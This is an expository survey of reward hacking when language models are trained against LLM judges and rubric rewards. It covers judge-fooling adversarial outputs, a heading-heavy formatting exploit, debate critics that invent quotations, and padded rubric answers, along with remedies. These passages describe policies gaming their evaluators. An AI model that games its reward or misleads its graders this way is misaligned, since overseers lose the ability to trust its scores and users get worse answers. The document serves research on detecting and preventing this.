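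A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the policy's earlier training because such flaws were otherwise too rare to take hold within 300 steps. The study therefore shows how exploitation starts, but not how common it is in practice. It also used short mathematical answers, which the judges compared with a correct reference answer.

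Training against a model's verdicts doesn't always end this way. Beam's reward came from a generative reward model, a scorer that writes its verdict as text. The first training recipe collapsed when the policy learned to exploit this scorer. Under the final recipe, which included a penalty for long answers, Beam's results on the developers' own comparison test kept rising. That test predicted a 56.5% win rate for Beam against the model GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3% of comparisons.

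### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge provides a more reliable training reward if it reasons before giving a score. They used a wide range of user requests with no single correct answer. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the gold judge score the policies' answers.

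Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge hacked it. The training judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking, but neither they nor a KL penalty with a coefficient of up to 0.1 prevented it. When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising. A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict whether the gold judge's scores would rise or fall.

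| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect) | Gold judge's scores for the policy by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
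| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the policies' scores rose because the policies had learned to write adversarial outputs, meaning text that raises a judge's score without serving the user. They inspected 100 outputs from one policy by hand and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge was already instructed to treat such text as very poor, and several rewrites of the instructions didn't help.

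The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored about 90% against the baseline model, higher than several much larger models. Policies built from the study's other two starting models scored lower.

A second, stronger judge is therefore a poor check on the first. The smaller judges learned to reason like the gold judge and may have picked up its weaknesses, so that the same outputs fooled both. That would fit the failure of the judge that never saw the gold judge's reasoning. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, but it and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so its vulnerability doesn't show whether the outputs would mislead other companies' models.

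### A formatting style that passed for correct answers

A policy can mislead a judge with something as ordinary as headings. Jinyan Su describes an accidental case in *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026). Su was training several models with different mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs behaved strangely. In that run, a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the known correct one. After about 400 steps, the pass rate rose sharply on both HotpotQA and SimpleQA, a test of factual questions that Su had kept out of training.

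On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o passed 31.3% of the trained model's answers, compared with 5.3% for the starting model. But only 6.7% of the trained model's responses contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before training. Of the responses that GPT-4o marked correct, 85% did not contain it. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as the share of "correct" responses, but its table shows a share of all responses.)

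The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled as context. GPT-4o graded consistently, giving pass rates between 32% and 34% in five repeat runs. To isolate the effect of style, Su had GPT-4o reformat the other models' answers without changing their content, and their pass rates rose by 7 to 13 points.

Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers meant the same thing. The exploit hasn't returned in many later runs. The shorter instructions may be the reason, but the exploit had appeared in only one run of 16 before the change.

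GPT-4o was given the correct answer throughout, so this reward included an external check, but the judge misapplied it. The problem would be harder to spot in long answers. Headings add nothing to a one-line fact, but they often help the reader of a long explanation, so a judge can't simply ignore them.

### Debate before a judge

In debate, a second model criticises each answer before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, tested this on problems like those in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers hid the known answers from the judge and used them only to measure results. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and was not updated during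 training.

One copy of the policy, called Alice, writes a solution. Another, called Bob, writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles, but only Alice's first answer matters afterward, because Bob's critique is there to make the reward more accurate.

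In the baseline, which had no Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The best accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate, and 77.3% for a policy whose reward came from checking the hidden answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that policy.

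The two-point gain is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without the hidden answers can't tell when to stop training. Part of the stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to Alice's solutions. The other single-player methods the team tried did worse than the baseline. The policy exploited the judge faster when it compared two solutions instead of assessing one, even though comparison may separate answers more finely, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

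Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. Some critiques identified real gaps in the reasoning, but others quibbled over wording or used capital letters and bold text for emphasis. In early runs without a length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. The team then limited critiques to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge, Bob began to invent quotations, and letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. In a concurrent experiment that the paper discusses, Wells and colleagues also saw accuracy rise, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections.

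This experiment did not include long-form answers, and its result may not carry over to them. In mathematics, a judge can check an objection by redoing the step. For the advice about preparing for an operation, debate should help most against SHORT, since Bob could list the missing points and the judge might recognise that they matter. Against INVENTIVE, Bob could say which claims are false, but a judge without documents would have only Bob's word against Alice's. Bob would also earn reward by persuading the judge that FULL's true claims were false. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones where no objective answer exists. The 150-word limit is another obstacle, because it leaves fewer than eight words for each of FULL's 20 claims.

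The results of debate on long answers would also be difficult to measure. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as correct. The reasoning-judge study did this, and the policies learned to fool the stronger judge as well. A trial of debate would therefore need people with access to the evidence to check at least a sample of the results.

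## Rubrics: scoring an answer against a list of criteria

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a model uses to score a long answer. It sets in advance what matters and how much, which a judge giving one overall score has to decide again for each answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing, where teachers use rubrics to grade essays consistently. Some rubrics grade each quality on a scale, but most of those used as rewards consist of statements that the model marks as met or not met.

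### From one question to one number

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. They gave a language model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a marker could check separately. The model also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

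One question concerns a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric, slightly shortened, is this:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | Essential | 5 |
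| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit | Important | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 3 |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
| Gives only the full calculated amount, with no warning about overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

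Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give a formula that turns such marks into a reward:

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, v_k(y)}{\sum_{k} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k(y)$ is 1 if the statement is true of answer $y$ and 0 if it isn't. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer loses points when the statement is true. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, 22 here, so an answer with every merit and no faults scores 1.

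An answer that gives only "about 150 mEq over the first four hours" scores 5/22, or 0.23. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's values correctly but then recommends all 780 mEq without a warning scores (5 + 3 − 1)/22, or 0.32. The second answer gets the higher reward even though it recommends about five times the safe dose.

For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with one value per label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They also reworded the pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earns credit. The maximum is now 5.3 points. The short correct answer gets 1.9 points, a score of 0.36, and the overdose answer gets 1.7 points, a score of 0.32. This reverses the ranking of the two answers, although the rubric still covers the same seven things.

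A stricter rule sets the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for questions about images. Under this rule, the answer with the overdose would score zero, but so would the short correct answer, because it omits the formula, which this rubric lists as essential.

Careful weighting has helped less than one might expect. Gunjal and colleagues tested variants on part of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Penalties can also lower the score. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got 66.2 on HealthBench with positive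 criteria alone and 63.2 when they added negative ones, a drop they attribute to the marking model being less accurate on negative criteria.

### Marking the criteria

Tkachenko and colleagues show their marking model the answer and a single criterion, without the original question, and collect three verdicts. This works only if the criterion is self-contained. The model can apply "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours", but not "gives the right dose", because that criterion doesn't state the dose.

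For some criteria, a program can make the final comparison. In Yu and colleagues' system, a model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model is not given the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting one from the answer. A judge scores the criteria that need interpretation.

Marking one criterion is easier than judging a whole answer, but small models still make many mistakes. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4.1 on 76.4% of 11,446 marks, a 32-billion-parameter model on 87.6%, and a 235-billion-parameter model on 87.9%. GPT-4.1 is a reasonable standard for this task, since according to *Health-SCORE* (2026) it agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

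These errors affect the policy. When Li and colleagues changed only the marking model, the policy's HealthBench score ranged from 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter marker to about 66 with the two largest markers.

Marking each criterion separately also multiplies the number of judgments. Scoring 16 answers to one question on seven or eight criteria takes about 120 judgments. The cost can still be modest in a small run. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), judging cost about $12 over 50 training steps.

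### One score for the whole list

An alternative that takes less compute is to give a judge the question, the answer and the complete rubric, and ask for one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, because the judge decides how to combine the criteria. It produced their best policies overall. They think fixed weights can be brittle, which fits the bicarbonate example.

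The drawback is that nobody can see how the judge reached its score. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well judges use rubrics, one rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but still preferred that answer for its better explanation. A weighted sum would at least have recorded the failure and deducted points for it.

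Gunjal and colleagues also argue that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion. If the only criterion is "matches the known answer" and its weight is 1, the formula returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that rubric scores are reliable. A rubric could also have "the essay is moving" as its only criterion, and no program can check that against a known answer. The same is true of most criteria for long answers.

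### Two experiments from July 2025

Two papers published in the same month did much to popularize the method. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their main baseline was the same judge scoring each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric reward beat it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is more reassuring because multiple-choice questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so part of the gain there could come from the model learning the judge's preferences. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

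A second set of runs, trained and tested on separate parts of HealthBench, helps to show where the gain came from.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

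A rubric without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer without a rubric, and using both helped most. The policy still reached 32.7% when GPT-4o-mini, which marked the answers, also wrote the rubrics without reference answers. Writing the criteria down before marking therefore seems to help even when they don't come from a stronger model.

The other paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), is about following instructions. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had a 72-billion-parameter model write a checklist for each. The same model scored two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Where a program could test an item, they averaged its result with the model's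 score. They then kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

This last step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. The policy doesn't generate new answers during training, so it has fewer chances to find weaknesses in the checklist than under GRPO.

| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
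|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model meets detailed requirements, while the other two compare its answers with another model's. On a fifth test, IFEval, checklists raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while every alternative lowered it. Checklists were the only source of preferences that improved results on all five tests.

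The paper's title is still too strong. Training with the Skywork reward model gave far better results on AlpacaEval and slightly better results on Arena-Hard, so checklists were better mainly at teaching the model to meet stated requirements. The comparison with the same judge is stronger evidence for the method, since the checklist was the main difference and it improved every score. As with judges, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to usefulness in training. Skywork was better than the checklists at predicting which answer people prefer on a standard test, but training on it lowered two of the five results.

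### Where the criteria come from

Experts are the obvious people to write rubrics, but they are expensive. Lyu, Wang and colleagues reduced the cost by having GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. Physicians then corrected the drafts, and a second physician had to approve each set of changes. The project took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173. That is about $2 and five minutes of physician time per question, which is cheap for medical expertise but left little time for each rubric.

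A model can write a rubric by extracting the expected facts from a reference answer, as in the bicarbonate example. Any omissions or errors in the reference then carry over to the rubric. Even a good expert answer may be incomplete. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the answers physicians wrote for HealthBench didn't score highly on HealthBench's own criteria.

Published documents can supply criteria for questions that nobody has answered yet. Li and colleagues describe earlier projects that took criteria from academic surveys and web pages. A survey article records what specialists in a field consider important, so a question based on it already has a list of points that an answer should cover.

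The remaining approach compares good and bad answers. Viswanathan and colleagues had four models of different sizes answer each instruction, then asked for a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. They thought checklists written from the instruction alone might just repeat it. Training on the comparison-based checklists gave 75.3 on FollowBench, against 72.8 for those written from the instruction alone, though both kinds did equally well on InFoBench.

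Tkachenko and colleagues turn the comparison into a measurement. They collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, then compute

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

for each criterion $c$. If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones pass, $e(c)$ is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. They delete criteria that score below −0.10, since weak answers pass those more often. They also have a model write deliberately bad answers that satisfy the current rubric, and add criteria for the faults that the rubric missed. A 9-billion-parameter policy trained on the resulting rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the best competing generator.

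This method assumes that whatever distinguishes the strong model's answers makes them better. If the strong model uses more headings, a criterion that rewards headings will pass the test too.

### Do expert rubrics train better models?

*ClinAlign* has the most direct comparison from 2026. Lyu, Wang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 7,034 questions with three kinds of rubric. Before training, the model scored 40.6 on HealthBench. It scored 46.9 after training with rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1, and 51.0 when physicians had corrected those drafts. For the third kind, the researchers grouped the corrected rubrics by theme and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles, such as how to word advice when an emergency is possible. GPT-5.1 then wrote new rubrics from the relevant principles, and the model trained with these scored 51.1.

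So expert correction added about four points, and a model given the experts' principles could reproduce this gain and apply the principles to questions no physician had seen. Adding 16,872 such questions raised the score to 52.9. But on a separate measure of medical safety and ethics, the uncorrected drafts scored 85.3 and the physicians' versions 81.7. HealthBench may favour rubrics edited by physicians because its criteria also come from physicians.

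In the earlier HealthBench runs by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics written from reference answers did about as well as physicians' rubrics. This also suggests that expert knowledge matters more than having an expert write each rubric.

*RubricBench* shows a much larger gap, but it measures judging rather than training. Zhang and colleagues gave seven judges 1,147 pairs of answers, first with rubrics the judges wrote themselves and then with rubrics written by people. The human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 57.8% to 84.9%.

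The judges' own rubrics often missed requirements the user hadn't stated. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, and only the human rubric noted that this was unrealistic.

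Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer looked better or contained hidden errors, which probably explains why the gap is much wider than in *ClinAlign*. Ordinary training questions contain fewer such traps. A policy trained on many of these traps would learn from the generated rubrics to guess instead of asking.

### Facts and opinions on the same list

A rubric can look more objective than it is, because the marker scores both a word limit and a matter of taste as 1 or 0. The two criteria differ in what the marker compares the answer with.

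| Criterion | Who marks it | What the answer is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "dense" | A program | The text itself |
| Is under 300 words | A program | A fixed number |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | A model | A dose from a reference answer |
| Avoids misinformation | A model | Whatever the model believes |
| Has a logical flow | A model | The model's taste |

The first two criteria are external checks. The third is too if the dose came from an expert or a document. If a model supplied the dose from memory, the criterion only tests whether two models give the same dose. The last two criteria are still opinions. Splitting an overall judgment into "well organised", "clear" and "accurate" makes it easier to inspect but adds no information that the judge didn't already have.

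A program can also misjudge the part of an answer that matters most. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish. A garbled mixture of several languages got full marks from the program and zero from the judge with the checklist. The researchers combined the two because each catches some of the other's mistakes.

### Scoring the four sample answers

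For factual questions, a natural rubric has one criterion for each key point. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses this format for long answers, with a description of each point, a note on whether it is required, and supporting evidence where a reference is available. The advice about preparing for an operation has eight key points. With eight equally weighted criteria and a marker that makes no mistakes, the group's mean reward is 0.625.

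| Answer | Rubric reward | Advantage (reward minus mean) | Advantage divided by std | The same figure under factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.18 | +0.82 |
| FULL | 0.875 | +0.25 | +0.78 | +0.32 |
| PADDED | 0.375 | −0.25 | −0.78 | +0.57 |
| INVENTIVE | 1.00 | +0.375 | +1.18 | −1.70 |

The rubric corrects the main fault of the precision reward. SHORT and PADDED now become less likely, as they should, and FULL is reinforced more strongly than before. But INVENTIVE gets the highest score, because it covers every key point and its ten false claims don't lower its score. No criterion concerns the truth of the rest of the answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that a policy can exploit any quality that an incomplete rubric leaves out.

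Adding a ninth criterion, "contains no false claims", doesn't move FULL above INVENTIVE, because FULL has two false claims and both answers fail it. With equal weights, INVENTIVE still leads by 0.89 to 0.78. Giving the new criterion more weight doesn't change their order, since both answers lose the same amount, and once it counts for more than six of the others combined, SHORT ranks first. A yes-or-no mark treats two false claims the same as ten. To rank FULL first, the reward has to count how many claims are true as well as how many key points the answer covers, and the marker needs evidence to check the claims against.

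## How models exploit rubric rewards

INVENTIVE got the highest score because its rubric left something out. A policy can also score well because the verifier credits something the answer doesn't contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A more accurate verifier should make the second failure less common, but it can't fix the first because it can't apply criteria that are missing from the rubric.

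Researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They ran the training twice in each subject and changed only the verifier, the model that marked answers against the rubric's criteria. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical marks and 76% of science marks. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both subjects but cost much more to run. The panel took no part in training.

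### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

When the reward rises, some of the increase may be real improvement and some may be mistaken credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 25 steps and looked only at the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous copy. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

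$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion for 300 test questions, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel says the answer doesn't meet the criterion. If the new credits are worth 50 points and the panel rejects 20 of those points, the rate is 40%.

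| Subject | Weak verifier, first checkpoint to last | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-verifier runs, most of the rubric criteria that the policy newly got credit for were not met in its answers. This doesn't seem to be limited to small policies. In medicine, the share of new credit that was undeserved also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

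Some of the rise may occur because real improvements run out, so a steady rate of mistaken credits makes up a larger share of new credits. But the medical policy also got worse on HealthBench, which was not used in its training. Under the weak verifier, its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. Under the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

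The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, its unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally. Human experts agree with one another roughly as well on such marks.

The researchers then had language models describe and classify 53,447 cases where credit was given by mistake. The cases fell into three kinds of error, in similar proportions. The examples here apply each kind to the question about sodium bicarbonate.

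| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | Shows the calculation only |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit | Recommends a partial dose and gives no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Recommends "a cautious dose of bicarbonate" |

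In the first error, the verifier accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, even though the grading instructions required it to reject such answers. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy produced more and more answers that came close enough to a criterion to pass, apparently without discovering one special trick.

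### When the marks are right and the answers get worse

A strong verifier removes most of these errors, so the medical run that used one is the best place to look for faults in the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

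Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model had moved towards INVENTIVE, covering more and getting more wrong. However, the judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller gap. The size of the decline also depends on the questions, and the same model lost only 0.24 points of overall quality on those from HealthBench.

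The proposed explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Among 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as particular facts, lists of symptoms, disclaimers or a certain style. Criteria that required the answer to be correct, or to avoid something, carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

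During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. For a given question, checkpoints that met more presence criteria tended to give longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) with more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so the number of false claims seems to have risen mainly because the answers made more claims overall. To show that the imbalance causes the decline, someone would have to change the rubrics and train again.

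### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes experiments of this kind, although the main ones changed how the criteria were combined into a score, not their wording. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness was the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer got the main decision right for the user, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

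| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

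The policy trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer not bury the referral in text.

A weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easier points. In a test on the starting model's answers before any training, adding a mention of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping criteria removes much of this incentive because the answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, so a reminder to drink water can't compensate for a missing referral in the same group.

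Changing the arithmetic recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that the sum is part of the cause, but it can't be the whole cause, because every version still ended far below the starting model. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group of criteria as one requirement and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something such as delay urgent care. ProRubric reached 36.8, no better than asking for one score for the whole list. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

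Grouping the key points wouldn't be enough for the advice about preparing for an operation. Suppose the eight points form two groups of four. SHORT and PADDED complete neither group and score 0, FULL completes one and scores 0.5, and INVENTIVE still scores 1. A failure clause about dangerous falsehoods could lower INVENTIVE's score if the judge recognised its falsehoods, but FULL's two errors might trigger the clause too.

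The study also shows that judging without a rubric can be unreliable. In medicine, two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1%. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing, so training on a weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse.

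### Knowing when to stop

A developer who can't prevent exploitation might at least stop training before the exploitation does much harm. The training reward doesn't show when to stop, because it usually keeps rising, and grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric.

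A model scores much higher on a rubric when it can read the rubric before answering. The panel gave the untrained medical model a reward of 0.25 for its ordinary answers and 0.75 when its prompt included the criteria. Training with the weak verifier never raised the reward for ordinary answers above 0.38. The gap between the rewards with and without the rubric in the prompt measures how far the model still is from writing equally good answers without seeing the rubric.

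At each checkpoint, the researchers give the policy a question $x$ with its rubric $C$ and sample ten answers. They then compute the probability that the same policy assigns to each answer $y$ with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}\right]$$

If a typical token has probability 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

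Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing in mid-training. In every run, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. Using the gap to decide when to stop training helped only slightly, however. Across medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the narrowest gap lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the highest training reward.

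The signal also can't capture what the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the strong-verifier medical run, the gap kept closing to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Removing criteria at random

To show that a remedy works, researchers have to test it with something other than the rubric and verifier used in training. A stronger judge with different criteria can catch credit that the training verifier gave by mistake. It may still miss faults that most rubrics share, such as rewarding added content and rarely penalizing it. To find those, researchers need human reviewers, known answers or some other check.

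*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) starts from the idea that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit, because a shortcut that satisfies "well organised" earns points at every training step and on every question with that criterion. The method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three. It scores all rollouts for a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

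The Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, or on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. Both the judge and the rubrics differed from those used in training. Each cell in the table below gives the best score in the run, then the average over steps 400 to 600.

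| Policy and test | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 → 28.2 | 30.9 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| 8 billion, ResearchQA | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 69.8 → 57.4 |
| 4 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 → 23.2 | 28.0 → 23.9 | 28.8 → 26.2 |
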